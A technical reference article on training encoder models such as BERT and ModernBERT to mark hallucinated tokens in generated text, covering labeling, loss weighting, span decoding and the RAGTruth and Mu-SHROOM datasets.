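# Fine-tuned encoder classifiers for token-level hallucination detection in generated text

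## What token-level detectors label, and the encoders behind them

Token-level hallucination detection means marking which words of a machine-written text are false or unsupported. Large language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so errors are hard to find from the prose alone. Since about 2020, researchers have trained encoders, language models that analyse a finished text instead of writing one, to estimate the probability that each word of an answer is hallucinated.

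The example below is shortened from an invented earnings story in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Bold type marks the wrong words.

| Source article | Generated summary |
|---|---|
| TechCorp had third-quarter revenue of $2.1 billion; analysts had expected $2.3 billion. Chief executive Jane Smith blamed the shortfall on supply chain trouble in Southeast Asia. | TechCorp **exceeded** analyst expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. Jane Smith, its chief executive, **praised the strong results** despite supply chain problems. |

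The revenue figure and the mention of supply chains are correct. "Exceeded" contradicts the article, in which Smith explains a shortfall and doesn't praise anything.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a stretch of generated text that the source does not support or, where there is no source, that is false or inconsistent. The first half of that definition comes from work on translation and summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained a span (an unbroken run of words) that the document did not support. They did not count paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the document.

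They also divided hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, as both bold stretches in the TechCorp summary do. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside it. In one of their cases, two systems summarized a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's bid to become mayor of London, and both produced extrinsic hallucinations. One called him "Nigel", a name that appears nowhere in the article. The other said the election was in 2016, which is true but also missing from the article.

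So text that its source doesn't support can still be true, and this applies to intrinsic errors as well. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a source that wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001. An answer that gives the correct year, 1998, contradicts the source and counts as an intrinsic hallucination. Researchers disagree about whether true additions do any harm. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept them when they improved the summary, but a detector trained only on labels for support will tend to flag them anyway.

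The terms have shifted since 2020. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for text that is inconsistent with the generator's training data, and treats factual accuracy separately. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks it in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The answer "Tokyo" would be wrong, but it would not be a hallucination under this definition, because it agrees with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this newer distinction and uses different benchmarks for each side of it. The older, source-based sense is easier to use for marking individual words, because an annotator can check a word against a document but can hardly check it against a training corpus.

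### From whole answers to single tokens

A detector can label text at several levels of detail. A response-level detector gives the whole TechCorp summary one label, "contains a hallucination". A sentence-level detector would flag both sentences, including the correct revenue figure in the first. A span-level detector gives the start and end of each bold stretch. A token-level detector labels each token, the word or part of a word that a language model handles as one unit, as 1 for hallucinated or 0 for not.

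Token and span labels convert into each other fairly easily. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The detector gives each token a score between 0 and 1, a threshold (0.5 in their experiments) determines which tokens it flags, and each run of neighbouring flagged tokens becomes one span. In the other direction, any token that overlaps a marked span gets the label 1. Because people mark whole stretches of text, neighbouring tokens tend to share a label, but a detector that scores each token separately can leave gaps in the middle of a phrase. *CORTEX* (2026), a detector that uses a language model's internal states, smooths its scores along the text for this reason.

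Token-level labels show where the errors are. A person checking the TechCorp summary can go straight to the five flagged words out of 22, and an editing program can replace only those words. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) proposed token-level detection against a source as a separate task in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*. They wanted to use the labels to diagnose model outputs and flag risky ones. They also pointed out that most faulty outputs are only partly wrong, so the correct parts can still be used as training text. Translation researchers already had a related task, word-level quality estimation, which predicts whether each word of a translation is correct, but it generally did not separate clumsy wording from wrong content.

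Token labels work poorly for omissions. If the summary had left out the shortfall altogether, there would be no wrong word to mark. Zhou and colleagues leave incomplete outputs unlabelled. A dropped "not" is harder to handle because it makes the remaining words false. When "this is not a book" becomes "this is a book", they treat "this is" as the smallest span to mark. Even without omissions, where a span starts and ends is partly subjective. One annotator might mark "exceeded" and another "exceeded analyst expectations", and this difference affects any score that counts tokens.

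The most common such score combines two others. Precision is the share of the tokens a detector marks that really are hallucinated. Recall is the share of the hallucinated tokens that the detector marks. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and it stays low if either of them is low. Suppose a detector marks "exceeded analyst expectations" and "praised" in the TechCorp summary, and count each word as one token. Two of its four marked words are in bold, so precision is 0.50. It has found two of the five bold words, so recall is 0.40, and F1 comes to 0.44.

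### What the detector has to go on

In grounded detection, the detector receives the output along with its source, which can be a news article, a set of retrieved documents, or data returned by a software tool. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a colour converter returns red 95, green 72 and blue 54, but the answer gives 184, 147 and 115. The detector should mark only the three numbers in the answer. Grounded detection tests only for agreement with the source, so it does not mark an error that the output repeats from the source.

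Reference-free detection works from the generated text alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced it as a token-level task in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, along with a labelled dataset called HaDeS. They argued that for many uses, such as chatbots and automatic document completion, finding a reference may be as hard as writing the correct text. Some errors are detectable without a reference because the text contradicts itself, as when a biography says a woman's friends attended her funeral in 1926 and she gave birth in 1933. Other errors can be detected only with knowledge from outside the text. In "Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023", a detector can mark the name only if it learned in training that Jon Fosse won that year.

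The HaDeS paper also distinguishes an offline setting, where the detector checks a finished text, from an online setting, where it checks during generation and has only the preceding words. An online detector therefore lacks any clue that comes later. For example, one sentence in the dataset wrongly describes Joseph Margulies, a civil rights attorney, as a documentary writer before giving the title of his book on Guantanamo and presidential power. But an online detector can act before the reader sees the error. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) labels tokens as the generator produces them, so that the system can decline to answer when the risk is high. It covers only entities, because they have clear boundaries and a detector can judge them as they appear, while checking a whole claim means waiting for the end of the sentence.

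### How encoders represent text

Ivanov and colleagues sort current span-level detectors into two types. Generative detectors are language models that write markup around the spans that contain errors. Token classifiers are encoders with a small output layer that labels each token, so they don't generate any text.

An encoder first splits its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 30,000 entries in BERT, the model that made this design popular. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that initially reflects only the token and its position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, each layer using self-attention to update every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens. Base-size BERT has 12 such layers and produces a final vector of 768 numbers for each token. The final vectors are contextual, so "bank" gets different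 numbers in a text about rivers than in one about loans. BERT's input can also hold two texts with a separator between them. When one is the source and the other is the generated text, the final vector for "exceeded" in the generated text can carry information from the source about the $2.3 billion that analysts had expected.

Decoders, the models most people now mean by "large language model", are built in nearly the same way as encoders, except that each token can draw only on the tokens to its left. This restriction lets a decoder write text one token at a time, but it also means that a decoder's vector for "exceeded" contains no information from the words that follow.

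An encoder is trained in two stages. Pretraining sets its internal weights using large amounts of ordinary, unlabelled text. Fine-tuning then adds an output layer for a particular task and adjusts all the weights by training on labelled examples. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports that it takes at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's rented AI hardware, for any result in the paper.

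### Three ways of pretraining

A decoder is pretrained to predict each token from those before it. This does not carry over directly to a model in which every token can draw on every other, because the word to be predicted would leak into its own prediction. Devlin and colleagues avoided this in BERT by hiding words. Their procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to recover them from the text on both sides. Of the picked tokens, 80% are replaced with a special mask symbol, 10% are replaced with a random token, and 10% stay as they are. Not all are masked because the mask symbol never occurs in fine-tuning, and a model that had only made predictions at masks would be poorly prepared for real text. BERT was also trained on next-sentence prediction, in which it had to decide whether the second of two passages really followed the first, which was true half the time. The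 training text was 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia.

RoBERTa has the same architecture and masked-word task as BERT. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT had been trained too little. They increased the training text from 16 to 160 gigabytes, used much larger batches, and drew new masks each time they fed a passage to the model. They also dropped next-sentence prediction. Devlin's group had reported that removing it hurt performance, but Liu's group found that performance stayed level or rose slightly. They suggest that the earlier experiment may have removed the task but kept its two-passage input format.

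XLNet tackles a weakness in masking itself. When BERT has to fill two gaps, it predicts each of them without regard to the other. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, returned to predicting one token after another, as a decoder does, but in a random order that changes from passage to passage. For a text of *T* tokens and an order **z**, the training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p\left(x_{z_t} \mid \mathbf{x}_{\mathbf{z}_{<t}}\right)\right],$$

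the average log-probability of each token given those that come earlier in the order. Over many orders, every token gets practice with context from both sides. The words themselves stay where they are in the sentence, and only the order of prediction changes. In practice XLNet predicts only the last part of each order, about a sixth of the tokens, where the most context is available.

Yang et al. illustrate the difference with the sentence "New York is a city", in which the model has to predict "New" and "York". The table also includes a left-to-right decoder for comparison.

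| Model | Context for "New" | Context for "York" |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right decoder | none | New |
| BERT and RoBERTa, both words masked | is a city | is a city |
| XLNet, in the order is, a, city, New, York | is a city | New, is a city |

XLNet also omits next-sentence prediction, which did not consistently improve results in the XLNet paper's tests. After pretraining, researchers drop the parts that handle the shuffled order and can fine-tune the model much as they would BERT.

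There is still reason to build detectors on encoders, even though decoders have become far larger than any of these encoders and have had much more training. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by training pairs of models on the same data with the same recipe, so that only the direction of attention and the pretraining task differed. The encoders were better at classification and the decoders at generating text. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion, even after the decoder had extra training on an encoder's task. MNLI resembles checking an answer against a source, but it has one label per sentence pair rather than one per token. Newer encoders can also take longer inputs. *LettuceDetect* (2025), a grounded detector, uses ModernBERT, which accepts 8,192 tokens, compared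 with 512 for BERT.

All these encoders need labelled hallucinations to learn to detect them, because filling gaps in ordinary text teaches a model what is plausible, and hallucinations are usually plausible. The main alternative that needs no labels is uncertainty-based methods. These score each token by the generator's uncertainty, for instance by how low a probability it assigned to that token, so they need access to the generator's probabilities or to repeated samples of its output.

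## How an encoder is trained to label each token

Fine-tuning turns a pretrained encoder into a token classifier, using answers whose hallucinated spans are already labeled. For each answer, the encoder predicts the probability that each token is hallucinated, and the training program adjusts the encoder's weights to bring these probabilities closer to the labels. Detectors differ mainly in which labels they use and how heavily they count hallucinated tokens, which are usually rare.

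In a small example, the source is "The museum opened in 1978", the question is "When did the museum open?", and the answer is "The museum opened in 1987". Only "1987" is hallucinated.

### Building the input and the labels

An encoder reads a single sequence of tokens, so the program first joins the texts. KR Labs' *Training Your Own Model*, a guide from the company behind LettuceDetect, puts the source first, then the question, then the answer, with a start marker in front and a separator after each text. Kobus, Lancelot and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, tried putting the question before the source, putting it after, and leaving it out, and got better results with the question first. For chatbot replies, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, joined the last four turns of the conversation and some facts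 from a database into one segment, and made the reply a second segment. They gave every token a segment number, 0 or 1, so that the encoder could tell the evidence from the reply.

Zhou and colleagues added a correct version of the output as a third input during training. A detector could have found the errors just by comparing the two versions, so they randomly dropped 30% of the correct version's tokens for translation and 50% for summarization. They left the correct version out at test time because a user wouldn't have it. Including it would have raised F1 by less than one point on five of their six test sets and by about five points on the sixth.

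The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces called subwords. Annotators, on the other hand, mark characters. In KR Labs' data format, the label for the museum answer would have a start of 21 and an end of 25, counting from zero, with the end just past the last marked character. The tokenizer also returns each token's offsets, which are the positions of the characters it covers. If token *i* runs from character $a_i$ to $b_i$ and the marked span from $s$ to $e$, the token's label is

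$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max(a_i, s) < \min(b_i, e) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The overlap rule from the previous section uses offsets to give a token a 1 if any part of it falls inside the annotated span. If the annotator marked "1987" and the tokenizer splits it into "19" and "87", both tokens get a 1. If the tokenizer keeps the year whole and the annotator marked only "87", the entire token still gets a 1, so the labeled text can be slightly wider than the annotation.

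Many token classifiers follow a different convention, which Hugging Face describes in *Token classification*, a guide to its widely used software library. Only the first subword of each word keeps its label, and training ignores the others. Each word then counts once in the loss, whereas under the overlap rule a name that splits into five pieces counts five times. However, this convention can miss an error that starts in the middle of a word. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the invented function name `set_active_device` in `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`. If the program splits words only at spaces, the whole expression counts as one word. Its first subword is part of the correct `torch`, so the labels omit the error.

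The source and the question have no labels, but the software expects a value for every token. According to KR Labs' *Datasets*, LettuceDetect finds where the answer begins, then assigns −100 to every token before that point and 0 to every token from there on. It then changes the label to 1 for answer tokens inside a marked span. The museum answer ends up with the labels 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, after a run of −100s for the source and question. The loss function skips tokens labeled −100, so the classifier learns only two classes, 0 and 1.

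### From vectors to a loss

The encoder now processes the whole sequence and produces a final vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ for each token. In the simplest design, used by Kobus and colleagues, the output layer is linear. It computes two scores per token, one for "supported" and one for "hallucinated":

$$\mathbf{z}_i = W\mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{b}.$$

For vectors of 768 numbers, *W* and **b** hold 1,538 weights in total, which start at random values because pretraining had no use for them. Softmax turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

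$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_{i,1}}}{e^{z_{i,0}} + e^{z_{i,1}}}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that token *i* is hallucinated. It depends only on the difference between the token's two scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and "1987" gets 0.70 if its "hallucinated" score is higher by about 0.85.

The usual loss function is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Over the set *A* of answer tokens, the mean loss is

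$$L = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right].$$

Suppose that each word of the museum answer is one token and that a partly trained detector gives the following probabilities.

| Token | Characters | Label | Probability of hallucination | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0–3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| museum | 4–10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| opened | 11–17 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.105 |
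| in | 18–20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.083 |
| 1987 | 21–25 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.357 |

The losses add up to 0.617, so the mean is about 0.123. To reduce it, the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each weight. At the output layer, before averaging, a token's contribution to the gradient is $p_i - y_i$. "1987" contributes −0.30, which pushes its probability up, and the other four tokens contribute between 0.02 and 0.10 each, which pushes theirs down. The program then works back through the encoder's layers, using these values to adjust their weights as well.

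The loss is summed only over the answer's tokens because nobody has checked the source for hallucinations, and grounded detection treats the source as correct by definition. Labeling every source token 0 would also weaken the training signal, because the encoder would train mostly on tokens that are never labeled as hallucinated. If the source and question in the museum example came to 95 tokens, each with a predicted hallucination probability of 0.01, the mean loss would drop to 0.016, and the share of it due to "1987" would fall from 58% to 23%.

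The source tokens are masked from the loss, but the encoder's self-attention still includes them. The vector for "1987" in the generated text can therefore depend on "1978" in the source, and the gradient flows back along the same path, so the detector can learn to compare the two dates even though only "1987" has a label.

In practice, a program processes several answers at once as a batch. PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss*, a standard implementation of this loss, skips tokens labeled −100 by default. According to its older documentation, skipped tokens add nothing to the gradient and the loss is averaged over the rest. If this average covers the whole batch, an answer of 400 tokens has 80 times the influence of the five-token museum answer. Min and colleagues average within each answer first, which gives every answer the same influence.

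### When hallucinated tokens are rare

One token in five is hallucinated in the museum answer, but the proportion is often much lower. If only one token in a 100-token answer is hallucinated, a detector that gives every token a probability of 0.01 has a mean loss of 0.056. That is less than half the loss of the detector in the table, although this detector would never flag anything. Early in training, a model can therefore reduce its loss quickly by learning that hallucinations are rare, without learning to recognise them.

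The severity of this class imbalance depends on the data. In Kovács and colleagues' programming data, half the answers contain no error, and the rest have just under two labelled spans each, in answers that average about 1,800 characters. In Zhou and colleagues' test sets, annotators marked 11% to 18% of the tokens in translations as hallucinated. They marked 38% to 53% of the tokens in one-sentence news summaries from older systems, so those summaries need little correction for imbalance.

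A common correction is to multiply the loss of each hallucinated token by a weight *w* greater than 1, and then divide by the total weight instead of the number of tokens:

$$L_w = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_{y_i}\,\ell_i}{\sum_{i \in A} w_{y_i}}, \qquad w_0 = 1,\quad w_1 = w,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the unweighted loss of token *i*. With *w* = 2, the museum answer gives

$$L_w = \frac{0.020 + 0.051 + 0.105 + 0.083 + 2 \times 0.357}{4 + 2} \approx 0.162.$$

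The year's share of the loss rises from 58% to 73%, so classifying it correctly matters more in training. PyTorch also divides by the total weight when it averages the loss. In the PyTorch forum thread *Question about weight in CrossEntropyLoss*, Philipp asked why it uses the total for the batch rather than for the whole dataset. The answer was that this makes the result an ordinary weighted average. A single hallucinated token's influence on training therefore varies slightly with the number of other hallucinated tokens in its batch.

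Weights also change what the output means. Suppose that a fraction *q* of all tokens that look a certain way are hallucinated. Unweighted training pushes the detector's output for them towards *q*, but weighted training pushes it towards

$$\frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}.$$

If hallucinated tokens have a weight of 2 in the training loss, tokens that are hallucinated one time in three get an output of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector trained this way should ideally flag the same tokens as an unweighted one at a threshold of one third. It finds more errors and raises more false alarms than an unweighted detector at 0.5, and its outputs are too high to be read as probabilities.

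When Zhou and colleagues applied their method to translation quality estimation, where wrong words were the minority, they gave those words a weight of 2. Min and colleagues set the weights from the data, giving hallucinated tokens a weight equal to the proportion of clean tokens, and clean tokens a weight equal to the proportion of hallucinated ones. For the museum answer these weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the year counts four times as much as any other word, and the two classes have the same total weight. In their experiments this weighting raised F1 on all four mathematics benchmarks, with the detectors' recall on clean answers held at about 96% for a fair comparison. Their detectors are built on decoders, so the result may not carry over exactly to encoders. If the proportions are calculated separately for each answer, as in their formula, the clean tokens in an answer with no hallucinations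 get a weight of 0, so the detector learns nothing from that answer.

Reweighting is optional. ZaandaTeika, in *raghal-modernbert-large-en-v1*, describes a ModernBERT detector trained with class weights turned off.

### Soft labels and an added masked-word loss

Soft labels keep annotators' disagreements about span boundaries in the training data. Min and colleagues had several language models mark errors in each answer and used a weighted average of their annotations as each token's label. With equal weights, a token marked by three out of four models would have the label 0.75. The cross-entropy formula still works because $y_i$ can be any number between 0 and 1. The loss is lowest when the detector's output equals the label, though for a label of 0.75 this minimum is about 0.56 rather than zero, because the label gives some weight to both classes. Soft labels are meant to teach the detector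 to give high scores to the core of an error and moderate scores to words at its disputed edges, rather than to learn a sharp boundary that the annotators did not agree on.

Zhou and colleagues changed the loss in another way. They continued BERT's masked-word task during fine-tuning and added its loss to the detection loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha L_{\text{mlm}}.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.6 for translation and 0.5 for summarization. For the masked-word part, they used separate batches with only the source and the correct output, because a hallucinated output would have been misleading evidence for the hidden words. They hid half of the words. To fill a gap in a translation, the model has to find the corresponding words in the source, which is also useful for checking the translation. They found that the extra task improved detection, but training takes more computation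 because the model has to process the additional batches.

### Tags for boundaries

Labels of 0 and 1 cannot separate two adjacent hallucinations. If an answer names two people in a row and both names are wrong, the labels form a single run of 1s. BILOU tags solve this with five classes. B marks the beginning of a span, I a token inside it, L its last token, O a token outside any span, and U a span of a single token ("unit"). The museum answer becomes O, O, O, O, U. The hallucinated phrase "praised the strong results" becomes B, I, I, L, and a second error right after it would start with a new B or U.

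Das and colleagues used BILOU tags in their chatbot study, where most errors were names of people, films or organisations and a detector had to find the complete name. With these tags, the output layer computes five scores per token instead of two, and softmax works as before. However, each tag has fewer training examples, and the detector can produce impossible sequences, such as a B followed by an O.

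A conditional random field, or CRF, is one way to prevent such sequences. It learns an additional score $T_{u,v}$ for each pair of neighbouring tags and rates a sequence of tags **y** as a whole:

$$S(\mathbf{y}) = \sum_i z_{i,y_i} + \sum_{i>1} T_{y_{i-1},\,y_i}.$$

The program picks the label sequence with the highest total score, so a low score for "B then O" makes that pair unlikely. Das and colleagues tested a CRF, but their best configuration used an ordinary two-layer output network instead. Nearly all errors in their data are swapped names, so a CRF might still help where hallucinations are longer phrases. The LettuceDetect models and ZaandaTeika's detector all use two labels. Kobus and colleagues also use two, written as tags for inside and outside a hallucination.

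### Classifying a span given in advance

Sometimes the boundaries are known, for example because another program has already picked out all the names in an answer. The detector then needs to make one decision for the whole span and not one for each token. Pooling combines the vectors of the span's tokens into one. Max-pooling takes the largest value in each of the vectors' positions. For a span from token *s* to token *e*, position *k* of the pooled vector is

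$$w_k = \max_{s \le i \le e} h_{i,k}.$$

The output layer classifies this single vector, so the whole span gets one label. Max-pooling also preserves a strong sign of error in one token, which averaging would dilute. Das and colleagues apply max-pooling to the entire input when they want one label for a whole reply.

KR Labs' *lettucedect-v2-taxonomy-head* identifies the type of error in spans that a detector has already marked. It averages the vectors of a span's tokens, does the same for a short written description of each error type, and picks the type whose vector points in the most similar direction. The types are grouped into three main categories (contradiction, fabricated reference and unsupported addition), with 13 subcategories. Given correctly marked spans, the model chose the right category 82% of the time and the right subcategory 64% of the time.

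### Full fine-tuning and frozen encoders

A developer can keep all the pretrained weights fixed and train only the output layer. For a linear layer with two labels, this means adjusting 1,538 weights instead of hundreds of millions. Since the encoder never changes, the program can compute every token's vector once and store it, so each pass through the data takes very little time. One frozen encoder can also serve several tasks, each with its own output layer. When there are only a few hundred labelled examples, training only the output layer also makes the model less likely to memorise them.

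An output layer of this kind is limited to one vector at a time, so it can't compare "1987" with "1978" and can only use what the pretrained encoder has already stored in the vector for "1987". Pretraining shapes these vectors for predicting words, and they may not clearly encode a mismatch between two dates. Full fine-tuning also updates the attention layers, which can learn to find the corresponding passage in the source and add the result to the token's vector. Zhou et al., Das et al. and Kobus et al. all fine-tuned the encoder itself.

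Freezing makes more sense once a detector is finished. Kovács and colleagues froze theirs before adding a model that sorts errors into types. The added model therefore could not affect which spans the detector finds, but it also cannot correct the detector's mistakes. Across the full test set, the frozen detector had a span-F1 (F1 computed on overlapping characters) of 0.642, which fell to 0.461 when a span also needed the right type to count.

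### The LettuceDetect recipes

KR Labs released its first LettuceDetect models in 2025 and a multilingual one, LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base, in 2026. The two recipes have much in common.

| Setting | LettuceDetect (2025) | LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ModernBERT-base or -large | mmBERT-base |
| Parameters | 150 million or 396 million | 307 million |
| Training data | RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled answers in English | 145,250 examples from RAGTruth, code, tool output, structured documents and question answering in 14 languages |
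| Maximum input | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Batch size | 8 | 8, with gradients accumulated over 4 batches |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Epochs | 6 | 3 |
| Checkpoint chosen by | Token-level F1 | F1 for hallucinated tokens on development data |

In the 2026 recipe, the program joins the request, the source and the answer into one input of up to 8,192 tokens. It computes the loss only on the answer tokens, each labeled 0 or 1. It adds up the gradients from four batches before each weight update, which gives an effective batch size of 32 without holding 32 long inputs in memory at once. Training for three epochs, or passes through the training data, takes about 13,600 updates.

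The 2025 model trained on far less text. RAGTruth's training portion has 15,090 answers by ZaandaTeika's count, so six epochs in batches of 8 would take about 11,300 updates. The newer model gets a similar number of updates, but each uses four times as many examples. The recipe for the 2025 *LettuceDetect* models also specifies the AdamW optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight, and a weight decay of 0.01, which keeps the weights from growing too large.

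The learning rate controls the size of each update. It is small in both recipes because large updates could overwrite what the encoder learned in pretraining. Kobus and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both used a similar rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵.

Training saves several versions of the model, called checkpoints, and the one that does best on held-out data is kept. Accuracy is a poor measure for choosing it, because in the answer with one wrong word in 100, a detector that flags nothing is 99% accurate, though its F1 for hallucinated tokens is zero. Token-level F1 is a better way to choose a checkpoint, but the training itself minimizes cross-entropy. F1 changes only when a token's score crosses the threshold, so it has no useful gradient, and KR Labs' *Evaluation* is not quite right to describe it as what training directly optimizes. ZaandaTeika chose a checkpoint by how well it identified answers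 containing any hallucination. That suits a detector meant to reject whole answers, but it doesn't measure whether the detector finds the exact boundaries of a hallucination.

### From token probabilities to spans

Like Min and colleagues, LettuceDetect turns token probabilities into spans by applying a threshold of 0.5 and merging neighbouring flagged tokens. Each span runs from its first token's start offset to its last token's end offset. In the museum answer, only "1987" passes the threshold, so the output is the span from character 21 to character 25.

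The threshold is chosen separately from training. Kobus and colleagues noticed that their detector's probabilities for hallucinated tokens were generally too low, so they tuned the threshold on labelled validation data and set it below 0.5. This improved the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of characters marked by both the detector and the annotators divided by the number marked by either. The best threshold can differ for a new kind of text. LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base may also mark too few tokens in programming answers, where its precision is 0.62 and its recall is 0.43. A lower threshold would find more of the errors there but also produce more false alarms.

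Merging neighbouring tokens can produce spans that split words. If "1987" consists of the tokens "19", with a probability of 0.70, and "87", with 0.45, the detector marks only "19". Token classifiers for other tasks have the same problem. In an example from Hugging Face's *LLM Course*, a model that labels people's names returns the "S" in "Sylvain" as a separate result. A program can repair this afterwards by averaging the probabilities within each word or by extending a span to the nearest word boundaries. ZaandaTeika extended the spans in the training labels instead, so that the detector would learn from whole words.

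A detector can split a longer error into fragments. Suppose the words of "praised the strong results" get probabilities of 0.90, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.75. The detector then reports "praised" and "strong results" as two hallucinations. A character-level score hardly changes, since only "the" is missing, but the reader sees two errors instead of one, and a program that classifies errors by type would process each piece separately. Bridging gaps of one or two tokens fixes this case, but it can also join two separate errors and mark a correct word between them.

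A detector can also mark too wide a span. In an introductory example for *LettuceDetect*, the population of France is 67 million in the source but 69 million in the answer. The detector marks the entire sentence with a confidence of 0.99, although only the number is wrong. Raising the threshold is unlikely to narrow the span when the whole sentence scores so highly, so the detector has to learn narrower boundaries from its training labels.

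An omission leaves no wrong word to mark, so no decoding rule can recover it. If an answer omits a fact but gets everything else right, all its labels are 0, and the detector is trained to predict 0 for every token. Marking the missing fact would require extra label positions, such as one for each gap between tokens, and training data with omissions annotated at those positions. Neither LettuceDetect recipe includes such positions or annotations.

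## Human-labelled data and the scores computed from it

Training and testing a token classifier both require labelled answers. Most of the human labels in recent work come from two collections, RAGTruth and Mu-SHROOM. RAGTruth is in English and large enough to train on. Mu-SHROOM covers 14 languages, but only its validation and test answers have labels.

### RAGTruth

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and a generator answers from them. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 inputs of this kind to six generators and kept one response from each generator to each input, for a total of 17,790. They didn't insert any errors, and one of their prompts even told the generator not to make up information.

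| Task | What the generator received | Responses | Share with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | An everyday question and three retrieved passages | 5,934 | 29.1% |
| Data-to-text | The Yelp record of a restaurant or nightlife business, with up to three reviews | 6,198 | 68.6% |
| Summarization | A news article | 5,658 | 29.8% |

Niu and colleagues hired annotators through a professional vendor and required them to have good English and a bachelor's degree in English, communications or a related subject. Each annotator saw the source and all six responses on one page, marked the spans that contained hallucinated information, and assigned each span one of four types. Two annotators independently labelled each response, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably.

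| Type | Source | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The restaurant's record has "false" for reservations | The restaurant takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | A reviewer struggled to find a table because the place is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The record lists takeout | The restaurant offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A reviewer praises the happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

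The difference between evident and subtle isn't obvious from these examples, since an invented timetable seems at least as blatant as an invented delivery service. This ambiguity matters little for detectors trained on two labels, because they ignore the types.

Two other decisions affect the labels more. RAGTruth's annotators marked text that the source doesn't mention even if it may be true, in which case they added the flag "implicit_true". This flag is on 13.5% of the 14,289 marked spans. They also treated empty fields in the business records as "unknown", so they marked a hallucination if the field for outdoor seating was empty and the generated text said that the restaurant had none. These spans, flagged "due_to_null", make up 11.5% of the total, but 209 of the 354 spans in GPT-4's data-to-text responses. Reading an empty field as "no" would therefore discard more than half of GPT-4's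 marked errors on that task.

Niu and colleagues drew 150 inputs at random from each task for testing, which gives 2,700 responses, and left the other 15,090 for training. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split. All six responses to an input fall on the same side of the split, so no test document appears in the training data, although all three tasks and all six generators do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced 1,018 of the marked spans, about 7%. The rest come from Llama 2 and Mistral models released in 2023, so a RAGTruth score mostly measures how well a detector finds the mistakes of small or old generators.

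### Mu-SHROOM

In Mu-SHROOM, a task at the 2025 edition of the yearly SemEval competitions, 43 teams ran their systems on shared data. *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers built the dataset. They picked 200 Wikipedia pages, wrote a question that each page could answer, and had various generators answer without seeing the page. They selected answers that were fluent and relevant but seemed to contain hallucinations. Hired annotators highlighted the hallucinated spans and could consult any Wikipedia page. In the Chinese part, up to six people labelled each answer, and each person labelled 20 answers.

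The organisers published two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of annotators who marked a piece of text, and a hard label shows whether more than half of them did. If two of six annotators mark a name, its soft label is 0.33 and its hard label is 0, so the name counts as correct in any score based on hard labels. The organisers ranked teams by the hard labels and used the soft ones to break ties. According to ODESIA's *Mu-SHROOM-2025-es* (2025), a catalogue page for the Spanish part, the released files also include annotator IDs, so researchers can combine the individual annotations by a different rule.

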